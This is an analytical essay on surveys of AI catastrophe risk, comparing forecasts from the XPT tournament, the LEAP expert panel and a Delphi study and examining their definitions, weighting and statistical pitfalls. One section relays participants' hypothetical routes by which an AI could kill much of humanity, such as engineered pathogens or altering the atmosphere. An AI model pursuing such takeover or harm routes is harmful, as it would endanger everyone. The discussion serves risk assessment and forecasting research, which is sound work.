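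The forecasts also depend heavily on how AGI is defined. In the same survey, superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at only 13%, although their median date for an advanced AI system was 2060. The 2060 date was for a system with specified technical abilities, while the survey defined AGI as AI that was cheap enough to replace human workers or that had transformed the world. A forecaster can expect the abilities well before the economic change.

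The published conditional answers concern only extinction, so they don't show how much the arrival of AGI would have changed anyone's forecast at the 10% threshold.

### Arguments about killing on this scale

In their written summaries, teams less worried about extinction often began with the practical difficulty of killing so many people. They argued that leaving fewer than 5,000 survivors would require an AI to find people on every small island and in every jungle village, which would take enormous resources. One team noted that about two million people live in the Sahara and that perhaps ten thousand belong to uncontacted tribes, which need nothing from the rest of civilisation. Several teams added that an AI might attack people who could switch it off, but would have no reason to hunt down people in remote places such as parts of Papua New Guinea, who would pose almost no threat to it.

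Most of this applies only to extinction. An AI could pass the 10% threshold by killing people in a few dozen large cities, without reaching remote villages. One team did apply the logistical argument to the 10% threshold too. Another doubted that anyone, however intelligent, could design, build and deploy a biological weapon able to kill a tenth of humanity, because developing a new pathogen also takes a lot of laboratory work.

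A more general objection is that people would resist, which could limit a disaster of any size. An AI would need control of mines, chip factories and robot production before it could do without people, and governments would have time to notice and attack. One team listed the armed forces of the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Pakistan as obstacles. Another pointed out that AI could also strengthen defences, for example by speeding up vaccine design, though the team conceded that producing vaccines at scale would take time.

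More worried participants suggested that AI could cause a catastrophe through engineered pathogens, nuclear war, self-replicating nanomachines, control of supply chains, or technologies that nobody has thought of yet. Some argued that an AI able to improve itself could find methods its opponents cannot anticipate, and that a single careless developer would be enough for this to happen. The argument about unknown technologies is hard to refute, but it is also hard to estimate how likely such technologies are to cause a catastrophe.

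The best reply to the argument from remote populations was that an AI might not need to track people down to kill them. One team imagined a system that lowered oxygen levels in the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding. Another suggested that an AI might cool the planet because computers work better in the cold. Changes like these would reach even the Sahara and Papua New Guinea. An AI could make them without any hostility towards humans, but it would need control over the whole atmosphere, a far greater power than the ability to release a virus.

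A few of the proposed routes to catastrophe don't involve a superhuman system. One team described the use of ordinary, specialised AI in already dangerous areas, such as war, nuclear material and pathogens, or in critical systems such as energy, food and finance. Another feared that armed forces would adopt AI for strategic planning without understanding it, making nuclear war more likely. These possibilities matter most for disasters short of extinction. Another team argued that AI would probably have to reach general intelligence to cause extinction.

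The teams also disagreed about whether such dangers would become serious. Karger says that worried participants expected rapid progress, had less faith in efforts to give AI human values and thought people would keep deploying powerful systems because they are useful. The others expected progress to slow and risky systems to be regulated. He warns that these descriptions may not represent every participant's reasons fairly, because research assistants drew them from a huge amount of text.

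### Why few people changed their minds

Four months of argument had little effect. Between the first stage and the end, the superforecasters' median estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 0.5% to 0.38%, and the AI experts' fell from 6% to 3%. The gap halved from 5.5 to about 2.6 percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. The gap narrowed because the experts lowered their median by more, not because the superforecasters moved towards them.

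Karger hesitates to attribute even this change to persuasion. The difference is statistically significant if one treats the forecasts as independent, but they weren't, because teammates had read the same arguments and everyone was following the same news. In addition, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Karger considers this a serious problem for measuring how much people changed their minds, though he suspects that those who left wouldn't have changed theirs much.

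Karger and colleagues find the deadlock puzzling if participants were ideal reasoners, whose views would be expected to converge as they shared evidence. They think it makes more sense if people look for support for what they already believe, especially when a wrong forecast won't embarrass them in their lifetimes. As evidence, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years.

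An unbiased forecaster who expects AI to look fairly ordinary until it suddenly becomes dangerous would show the same pattern of ordinary short-range forecasts and extreme long-range ones. Karger himself says that the early part of an exponential curve is hard to tell from a flat line.

Some participants blamed the format. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one said their team consisted of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, when the questions were no longer fresh. Others wanted live conversation. The merged teams formed late, when many people were already tired, and the organisers did not require a minimum amount of discussion.

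A follow-up project suggests that better conversations would not have resolved the disagreement. The institute brought together 22 people, one group worried about AI and one sceptical, for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find the source of their disagreement. Participants spent roughly 50 to 100 hours on AI alone. According to Karger, they came to understand each other's arguments well, yet the worried group still put the risk by 2100 at about 25% and the sceptics at about 0.1%. They also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but the answer to the best single question they found would be expected to narrow the 25-point gap by only about one percentage point.

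The groups agreed more closely on some other questions. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that AI would outperform humans in at least 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years. That category included extinction, as well as the loss of at least half the population together with a large fall in wellbeing. Much of their dispute was therefore about when AI would become dangerous. These 22 people held unusually firm views, so the same may not be true of everyone in the XPT.

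### Recruitment and effort

To find experts, the organisers contacted university departments, AI laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. About 500 people applied. Two analysts judged their expertise from their publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. Those accepted included well-published AI researchers as well as graduate students and think-tank staff. Karger calls the group a convenience sample, meaning people who were available and willing, and says its members may have been younger than the experts people usually imagine.

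The expert group had strong links to effective altruism. According to the tournament's report, 42% of the experts had attended one of the movement's meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 44% had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on causes related to existential risk. These percentages describe all 80 experts, so the shares among the 32 AI specialists could be higher or lower. Either way, this group's median of 12% is not a fair estimate of what AI researchers in general believed in 2022.

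The experts' links to a movement worried about AI make their agreement weaker evidence than agreement among 30 people who had reached their views separately. The links don't show that the experts are wrong, since people may have joined the movement because they found its arguments convincing. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested that the experts who took part may also have been unusually open to unorthodox ideas, because spending months in a forecasting tournament is an odd choice for an expert but a normal one for a superforecaster.

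Selection may also have had the opposite effect. Karger suspects that some of the most worried experts were too busy trying to reduce the risks to take part. Three superforecasters told him they had declined because they didn't think the risks were real. If others declined for the same reason, superforecasters as a whole were even less worried than the XPT medians suggest.

Participants' accounts of the effort vary. One spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic question and thought most other people's notes were hasty. Another said that only about a third of the team joined the discussion, and recalled a teammate who thought that humanity could not be destroyed unless God decided to end the world. A third participant had seen forecasters give an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. Karger, who read the exchanges as they happened, thought some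 were excellent and compared others to two ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand.

Participants in both camps complained about ignorance. Some thought the superforecasters knew too little about AI, while another said that most of the people worried about AI had only a superficial understanding of machine learning.

A few absurd answers hardly affect a median, so copying is a bigger concern. One biology expert admitted to following everyone else's predictions on the AI questions because they had nothing to add. The AI experts' median excludes this person's answers, but some of the 88 superforecasters, most of them generalists, may also have copied. If so, the superforecasters' median reflects fewer independent judgements than the number of respondents implies.

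The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall on 38 short-range questions, so these results don't show which group deserves more trust. Karger warns that both groups could be wrong in the same direction, in which case averaging their estimates would not correct the error. He recommends checking whether a decision would change if one used the other group's number. When Clancy weighed the benefits of scientific research against the dangers of the technology it makes possible, the choice of group made a large difference to the result.

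## The 2026 forecasts of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The XPT recorded its participants' beliefs only in 2022, whereas LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, and the Forecasting Research Institute plans to continue it until 2028. LEAP's recent forecasts therefore come from people who have seen much stronger models arrive. Murphy and colleagues report that the panel had 339 experts at its launch in 2025: 119 who worked on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 from the AI industry and 68 economists. Most of the economists and just over half of the computer scientists were professors, and 20 of the industry group worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

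The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Most of the public group had been especially engaged participants in earlier research. The institute weights their answers to match the US population, but weighting can't make such engaged participants typical of Americans.

Not every panelist answers every wave. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) summarises responses from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Both the first wave and the eighth, which ran in April and May 2026, were completed by 264 experts and superforecasters. Even if they include all 60 superforecasters, more than 200 experts stayed with the project for nine months. Chance should affect LEAP's medians much less than the XPT's medians for AI catastrophe, which came from 30 AI experts.

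In the early waves, Murphy and colleagues attributed about half of the variation in experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. Profession explained little of the disagreement. Of 408 comparisons between expert groups, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. These comparisons covered only AI progress, so economists and computer scientists might still disagree about catastrophe.

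### An event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion

In one of Wave 9's questions about disasters, in May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that an AI-driven event would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. If such an event happens, both experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that it would come by 2035. Forecasters most often expected it to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems. They less often expected it to come from transport accidents or deliberate weaponisation.

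The two halves of the threshold, 50 deaths and $100 billion, differ greatly in size. For a different set of forecasts, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) treats 100,000 deaths and $220 billion in damage as equivalent, which works out to $2.2 million per death. At that rate, 50 deaths equal $110 million, about one nine-hundredth of $100 billion. Even at $10 million per death, the financial half would be 200 times as large as the other.

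Most of the 62% probably reflects the chance of 50 deaths, because a single event that did $100 billion of damage would be extraordinary. One airliner crash can kill more than 50 people. The losses from cyber-enabled crime that Americans reported to the FBI came to nearly $21 billion in all of 2025, and even assuming rapid AI progress, LEAP's experts gave only a one-in-four chance that the yearly total would reach $93 billion by 2031. Some panellists may have been thinking mainly of money, since cyberattacks came near the top of their list, but a cyberattack on hospitals or a power grid could also kill 50 people.

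The 62% is therefore roughly the probability of a bad accident that gets blamed on AI, not of a $100 billion AI disaster, and certainly not of one that kills a million people. For accidents of this size, deciding whether AI was responsible may be harder than counting the deaths. If a controller follows a faulty AI recommendation and two trains collide, forecasters could disagree about whether the crash was AI-driven or human error. Some of the remaining 38% may reflect doubt about attribution rather than confidence that the next 24 years will be safe.

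The public was less likely than experts or superforecasters to expect a deadly accident, but it was also less optimistic about AI overall. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in the previous wave, 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters. Superforecasters ranked highest on both measures. A person can hold both views, just as most people think cars are beneficial overall but still expect fatal crashes. The public generally expects slower AI progress than experts do, which would lower its estimates of both the benefits and the harm.

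Experts also gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Their median forecasts for the harm event imply about a 16% chance that it happens by 2031, so the typical expert seems to think a restriction could easily come first. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but this did not count as such a restriction because Anthropic had already released them.

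### Catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

For the 10% threshold, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists to assume a particular level of AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

In the institute's 2025 descriptions of the scenarios, AI under rapid progress writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. Under slow progress, household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes, but they are slower than most people and occasionally need help. A moderate scenario falls between the two.

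The table gives the experts' medians for a catastrophe directly caused by AI. The middle row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's later account of the same survey wave.

| Assumption about AI progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| None | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Rapid estimate divided by slow estimate | 12.5 | 5 | 5 |

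The institute's headline is that rapid progress makes a catastrophe about five times as likely. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the ratio is about twelve. The gap in percentage points, however, grows from less than one point by 2030 to eight points by 2100. LEAP's headlines are generally worth checking against the numbers. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) complains that the institute's blog summary of an earlier wave left out important nuance from the full report. That dispute was about when AI would outperform superforecasters, so Good Judgment has an interest in it.

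One reason for the higher ratio in 2030 may be that the scenarios describe AI only up to that year. A forecast for 2030 compares a world that has had extremely capable AI with one that hasn't. By 2050, AI in the slow-progress scenario has had another twenty years to reach that level, and many panellists expect it to. In the eighth wave, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median date of 2050 if they ever do. The 1% for 2050 under slow progress therefore includes the risk from powerful systems developed after 2030, and shouldn't be read as the risk from today's AI if development stopped.

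Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves policymakers and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller events to lead to protective rules first.

Other Wave 9 questions covered harm that a death toll doesn't measure. Without assuming a particular scenario for AI progress, the median expert expected the number of authoritarian states among the world's ten largest economies to stay at about two, China and Russia, through 2040. Assuming rapid progress, experts gave roughly a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would become authoritarian by 2040, because AI strengthens surveillance, censorship and repression. Under the same assumption, they gave a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100.

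The next wave, which ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026, asked about the expected benefits of rapid AI progress instead of updating the catastrophe forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert forecast 500,000 deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow.

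The two results can be roughly compared in lives. The forecast risk of a catastrophe by 2050 is 4 percentage points higher under rapid progress, and a catastrophe kills at least 800 million people, so the extra risk amounts to at least 32 million expected deaths. Saving 1.15 million lives a year would offset that in about 28 years. But those three diseases are a small part of the possible benefit, since experts also expected American life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 under rapid progress and 85 under slow progress. The calculation also assumes that faster progress causes the whole difference in risk, which the scenarios can't establish.

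### Combining the scenarios into one estimate

To turn these figures into an overall forecast, a person has to weight all three scenarios, including the moderate one:

Overall risk = (chance of slow progress × risk if slow) + (chance of moderate progress × risk if moderate) + (chance of rapid progress × risk if rapid)

The chances of slow, moderate and rapid progress must add up to 100%. Suppose a forecaster accepts the experts' 2050 figures of 1% risk under slow progress and 5% under rapid progress, and puts the risk under moderate progress at 2%. With a 30% chance of slow progress, 50% of moderate and 20% of rapid, the overall risk is 0.3 + 1 + 1, or 2.3%. Another forecaster who uses the same scenario risks but gives slow progress a 10% chance, moderate 30% and rapid 60% gets 0.1 + 0.6 + 3, or 3.7%. Their totals differ only because they disagree about how fast AI will progress.

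Leaving out the moderate scenario gives inconsistent estimates of the probability of rapid progress. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, the overall 2% for catastrophe by 2050 would imply a 25% chance of rapid progress. The same calculation gives about 24% for 2030 and 37.5% for 2100, but a forecaster's probability of rapid progress by 2030 doesn't depend on the date in the catastrophe question. A moderate scenario could account for the difference if its risk were close to the slow scenario's at first and rose later. The use of medians could also produce the difference by itself.

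The experts' direct estimates of 0.3%, 2% and 5% are the safest to use as overall figures. The scenario figures are more useful to a reader who disagrees with the panel about AI progress and wants to know what the panel's judgement of danger would imply under the reader's own view.

A reader might have good reason to give rapid progress more weight than the panel did. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and concluded that AI experts had underestimated the pace of progress and superforecasters had underestimated it more. If the panel's experts still make that mistake, their 2% estimate for 2050 is too low given how they judge the risk in each scenario, although they may have misjudged that risk too.

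### The misreported scenario question

The survey for LEAP's first report asked panellists to predict what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for reality. The report originally said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, which would have supplied the missing scenario probabilities. The pseudonymous blogger titotal showed that this misdescribed the question in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

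A predicted share of votes can't be converted into a probability without more information. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance. She expects 80% of panellists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. Her best prediction of the share is then 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10% = 24%. A second expert gives rapid progress only a 5% chance but expects 21% of panellists, rather than 10%, to choose "rapid" if it doesn't happen. His prediction is also about 24%, although he thinks rapid progress is a quarter as likely as she does.

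LEAP's scoring rule penalises the square of the error, so this kind of weighted average should score best. titotal doubts that many panellists worked it out. The scenario descriptions ran to more than three pages, with no reminder of the question at the end, and one superforecaster admitted misreading the question. Some of the answers behind the 23% are probably vote shares and others probabilities, and nobody can now separate them.

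Yarrow Bouchard was the first to notice the problem, and the institute corrected its wording after Bouchard and titotal raised it. The report now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger defended the form of the question because the institute will be able to score predictions about the panel's votes in 2030, when people may still be arguing about how fast AI progressed. He also thought the error didn't greatly affect the report's findings. titotal accepts that the rest of the report stands, but would have asked for the plain probability as well. Asking for both seems better, because answers that researchers can score are of limited use if their meaning is unclear.

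The error does not affect the catastrophe figures from Wave 9, because the panellists estimated the risk within an assumed scenario and did not have to predict anyone's vote. The error matters only when someone uses the 23% from the 2025 report as the weight on the rapid scenario.

The eighth wave gives a separate reason to avoid doing that. Among experts, the median probability that most panellists would ever agree that AGI exists was 80%, and the median expert put a 25% chance on this happening by 2039 if it happened before 2100. Multiplying the two gives about 20% by 2039. LEAP's definition of AGI covers only non-physical work, while the rapid scenario includes physical tasks and has to arrive by 2030. An expert with those views about AGI should give the rapid scenario much less than 20%. (Multiplying medians is only approximate, and the AGI question also depends on how colleagues will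 vote, but it would take a large error to bring the figure back up to 23%.)

Bouchard's other complaint, made in a comment on titotal's post, does bear on Wave 9. Bouchard argued that even the slow scenario was too ambitious, and put the chance of reaching it by the end of 2030 at well under 1 in 1,000. If that were right, the panel would have had no scenario for the most likely world, and its "slow" estimates would be too high for that world. The progress Todd describes makes this less of a worry than it was in 2025, but the complaint is still a good reason to read "slow" as one imagined future rather than a lower limit on progress.

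### AI's share of all catastrophic risk

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked for the probability of a catastrophe from any cause at the same 10% threshold. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave 15% by 2100, compared with 10% for a catastrophe caused by AI. The median of the experts' individual ratios of the AI probability to the any-cause probability was 67% under rapid progress and roughly 30% under slow progress.

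Dividing the medians for rapid progress also happens to give 67%, but the two methods can give very different answers. Suppose three people put the AI risk at 1%, 4% and 18%, and the total risk at 10%, 5% and 20%, respectively. Dividing the median AI risk (4%) by the median total risk (10%) gives a share of 40%. The individual shares are 10%, 80% and 90%, so their median is 80%.

AI's share is the chance that AI causes at least one catastrophe, given that at least one happens. Other causes could also produce catastrophes in the same scenario. The share doesn't measure the size of the risk, since someone who gives AI 0.02% out of a total of 0.03% has the same 67% share as someone who gives it 40% out of 60%.

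The estimates suggest that the extra danger in the rapid scenario comes from AI. Subtracting the 10% median for AI from the 15% median for any cause leaves 5% for catastrophes without AI. With no assumption about progress, the experts' medians for 2100 were 5% for AI and 10% for any cause, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, which also leaves 5%. Under slow progress, a 2% AI risk and a 30% share for AI imply a total of nearly 7%, which leaves about 5%. Subtracting medians is a crude method, but the result barely changes between scenarios. The typical expert appears to add AI risk to a fixed background of other dangers, even though AI might reduce some of them by improving medicine or worsen them by helping people build weapons.

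### Superforecasters, experts and AI models

In the XPT, the AI experts' median probability of catastrophe by 2100 was nearly six times the superforecasters'. The two groups look much closer in LEAP. Superforecasters gave the smaller harm event a higher probability than experts did, and both groups gave a 50% probability that a government will restrict a release by 2030. Both also gave an 80% probability that most panellists will agree AGI exists before 2100, with a median date of 2047 among superforecasters and 2050 among experts.

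Some of this agreement is new, as superforecasters have moved closer to the experts. In the first and eighth waves, panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which credit cards are a 7 and the rise of humans is a 10. Among people who answered both times, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06.

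Experts and superforecasters may still disagree about catastrophe. The institute's summary of Wave 9 gives the experts' medians at the 10% threshold but not the superforecasters'. A superforecaster could expect AGI in 2047 and a deadly infrastructure failure long before that, and still think, as many did in 2022, that killing a tenth of humanity would be extremely difficult.

LEAP's experts gave 5% for 2100, between the two XPT medians of 2.13% and 12%. The two studies chose their experts very differently, so comparing their results does not show that AI experts have become less worried since 2022.

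The Forecasting Research Institute has also begun to collect forecasts from AI models. On 10 September 2026 it asked GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro for the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe at the 10% threshold. It reports medians of 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, each higher than the LEAP experts' figure. For 2050 the individual models ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, so the choice of model made more difference than the choice between the two groups of human forecasters did for the smaller event.

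In July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark, which is a reason to take these numbers seriously. But that result comes from questions with known answers, and a model's skill on those may not carry over to forecasts about 2050 any better than a person's. The models were also presumably trained on many published forecasts of AI risk, perhaps including the XPT's, so their agreement with any human group is weak evidence that the group is right.

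## The Delphi study of 272 AI experts

LEAP's experts gave a 0.3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030. About half a year earlier, the specialists in the Delphi study gave a chance above 20% of "catastrophic" harm by the same year for two kinds of AI risk. The two studies use the word in very different senses, so the Delphi figures are hard to interpret without the exact question.

Saeri and colleagues ran the survey online in three rounds. The experts gave their first ratings, with optional comments, in September 2025. They could revise their ratings in October and November, after seeing charts of the group's answers and the other experts' comments. The form already contained each person's earlier answers, which saved time but also made it easy to leave them unchanged. Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds.

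The team found participants by emailing people from its own database, asking them to nominate colleagues, posting a form on which anyone could volunteer, and approaching professional networks. It invited 826 people through the database and the nominations, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. There is no response rate for the volunteers or the networks. The experts came from 37 countries, though 79% were from Europe or North America. More than half worked at universities or other research organisations, and only nine worked for a frontier AI company. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design but, according to the paper, did not influence the results.

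### Five levels of harm

The 24 risks range from discrimination and loss of privacy to AI systems that pursue goals of their own. Experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about. For each one, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this under two assumptions. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations would carry on as before, with no new safeguards aimed at AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks.

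MIT FutureTech, which ran the study with the University of Queensland, has published the full scale. It defines each level for ten types of harm, including the three below.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation |
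| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or an existential threat to humanity | $100 billion to more than $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

If a risk could cause several types of harm, the experts had to use the highest level that any of those harms would reach. A risk could therefore count as "catastrophic" in ten ways, nine of which required no minimum number of deaths. A power failure across several countries or a worldwide loss of privacy would qualify. Saeri and colleagues accept that these outcomes may not be equally bad. They suggest, for example, that authoritarian lock-in might belong at the same level as 100 million deaths rather than 1 million.

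The financial scale skips the range from $10 billion to $100 billion. The catastrophic level originally started at $10 billion, but experts in a trial run thought this was too low, and some AI-related risks already cost more than that every year. The researchers raised the threshold to $100 billion but left the "severe" level ending at $10 billion, because they thought a sixth level would make the task harder without adding much precision. A $50 billion loss therefore doesn't fit any level, and one expert asked in the comments where it belonged. Experts would have increased either the catastrophic or the severe figures, depending on whether they rounded such a loss up or down.

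### Results

Under business as usual, the experts' mean probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The table lists the five risks with the highest average severity. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals, and the last column is a minimum calculated from the published averages.

| Risk | Experts who rated it | Catastrophic, business as usual | Catastrophic, pragmatic mitigations | Severe, business as usual |
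|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% | At least 6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% | At least 7% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% | At least 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% | At least 16% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% | At least 18% |

These are not the five risks with the highest chance of catastrophe. The estimate for misalignment, in which an AI system acts against human goals or values, fell by 8 percentage points to 9% under pragmatic mitigations, so it must have started at about 17%, well above the estimate for false information. The ranking is also uncertain because the intervals overlap and a different set of people rated each risk. The count of 18 could easily have been different too, since the interval for false information extends below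 10%, and Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to the definitions of the levels could move individual risks across that threshold.

The paper plots the percentages for the "severe" level but doesn't print them. The minimum values in the table are calculated from the average severity scores. As MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains, each score is the average of the levels, numbered 1 to 5 and weighted by probability. False information scored 3.44. If the experts put 12.8% of their points on catastrophic (level 5), a share *s* on severe (level 4) and the rest on substantial (level 3), then 3 + (2 × 0.128) + *s* = 3.44, so *s* is about 0.18, or 18%. Any points on the two lowest levels would lower the average, so the share on severe would need to be higher to reach 3.44.

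The experts assigned at least 27% to severe and catastrophic harm combined for each of the five risks. This figure includes harms on the scale of a single plane crash or a large fraud, because "severe" starts at about 100 deaths or a $100 million loss. The category extends to a million deaths, so the estimates don't separate a disaster that kills 200 people from one that kills 900,000.

Pragmatic mitigations lowered the average severity of every risk. Besides the three in the table, only environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) stayed above 10% at the catastrophic level, and none of the 24 risks fell below 5%. The drop from about 21% to 12% for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks does not measure how well safeguards work, because the researchers described the mitigations only briefly, and one expert may have imagined strict testing laws while another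 imagined a voluntary code. Risks that started higher also had further to fall. One expert, whose answers shifted by about 5 points, wondered how much of such a round-number shift was bias.

Saeri and colleagues report that the experts' average severity scores clustered around "substantial", but that the experts still differed sharply after discussion over how likely catastrophe was.

### Experts who thought the threshold had already been crossed

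The experts' comments suggest that some of them were counting ongoing losses rather than a future disaster. One wrote that cyberattacks already do more economic damage each year than the catastrophic level requires. In another comment, an expert made the same claim about AI-assisted financial scams and put the threshold at $20 billion a year. That comes to $100 billion over five years, so the expert had apparently added up the losses from all scams over the whole period. The question allowed this because it asked about harm from a type of risk and did not require the harm to come from a single event.

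Unemployment can reach the threshold in the same way. One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lose their jobs for a year, the loss is $100 billion. The expert thought this could happen even in a future where humanity flourishes, and called the question "severely flawed". Another asked whether to count all the harm or only the harm beyond what would have happened without AI.

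Saeri and colleagues published three to five comments per risk, chosen partly because they reflected views that several experts shared. The selection doesn't show how many people reasoned this way, and one person may have written several of the comments. But a few such answers can change a mean a lot. If 8 of the 84 people who rated weapons and cyberattacks had put all 100 points on "catastrophic" because they thought it was already happening, the other 76 would have needed to average only 12.7% to produce the published mean of 21.0%.

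### Comparison with the XPT's forecasts for 2030

In the XPT, the median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 0.01% among superforecasters and 0.35% among AI experts. The Delphi mean for dangerous capabilities is about 60 times the XPT experts' median and more than 2,000 times the superforecasters'. Saeri and colleagues counted a much wider range of outcomes as catastrophic, so these gaps don't mean that the groups disagreed.

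The Delphi study's death threshold is about 800 times lower than the XPT's. How much higher its probability should be depends on how likely disasters between the two thresholds are, not on that ratio alone. In the 2008 Oxford survey, the median probability only halved, from 10% for a million deaths to 5% for a billion, though that question was about superintelligent AI and the whole period to 2100.

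Financial or political harm can also meet the threshold, and this probably matters more. It is hard to see how power centralisation could kill a million people by 2030, but much easier to see how it could lead to authoritarian lock-in. The size of this effect is unknown because the experts gave one probability for each level, without dividing it among the ten types of harm. LEAP's lower threshold has the same problem.

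The effect of using means is easier to assess because Saeri and colleagues have made their data public, so anyone can calculate the medians and see how far they fall below the means. Using means could explain the whole gap with the XPT's AI experts only if half of the people who rated dangerous capabilities put the probability of catastrophe at 0.35% or less and the other half averaged about 43%. Such a split is possible but unlikely, so the use of means is probably only part of the explanation.

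The five levels may also have pushed the estimates up. Someone with no opinion who spreads 100 points evenly gives each level 20%, close to the figures for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks. The experts didn't simply spread their points evenly, because that would give an average severity of 3 and both risks scored 3.49. But someone who adjusts from an even spread is unlikely to get down to a fraction of a percent. One expert mentioned leaving two levels at 0.1%, so the form seems to have accepted decimals. Anyone who used whole points and wanted to keep catastrophe possible had to give it at least 1%, nearly three times the XPT experts' median. Everyone used the same form, so the study can't show its effect.

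No one can measure how having experts rate only their own fields affected the figures. It may have raised them, but specialists aren't always the most worried. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth out of 24 when all 272 experts picked the three risks that concerned them most, but only 20th in the severity ratings, which came from specialists. This comparison is only suggestive, because concern and severity are different measures.

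Adjusting for the different time periods widens the gap. If the yearly risk were constant, the XPT experts' 0.35% over about eight years would shrink to about 0.2% over the Delphi study's five. The Delphi experts had also seen three more years of AI progress, but this probably explains little of the gap, because LEAP's experts had seen it too and their median for the 10% threshold was almost the same as that of the XPT's AI experts.

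Saeri and colleagues defend their figures as agreeing with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", which allows a tenfold difference. They cite a question on the forecasting website Metaculus about AI causing 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. That death threshold is a thousandth of theirs, so the comparison is weak evidence that the Delphi figures can be read as the risk of a million deaths.

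### Adding up the risks

The experts gave no overall estimate of the chance of catastrophe, and in MIT Sloan's press release, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the researchers warned against calculating one. The 18 risks at 10% or more can't be added together, because the total would be at least 180%. They can't be treated as independent either. If they were, and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85% (1 − 0.9^18). If the risks all described the same few disasters, the overall chance could be as low as 21.5%, the highest single figure.

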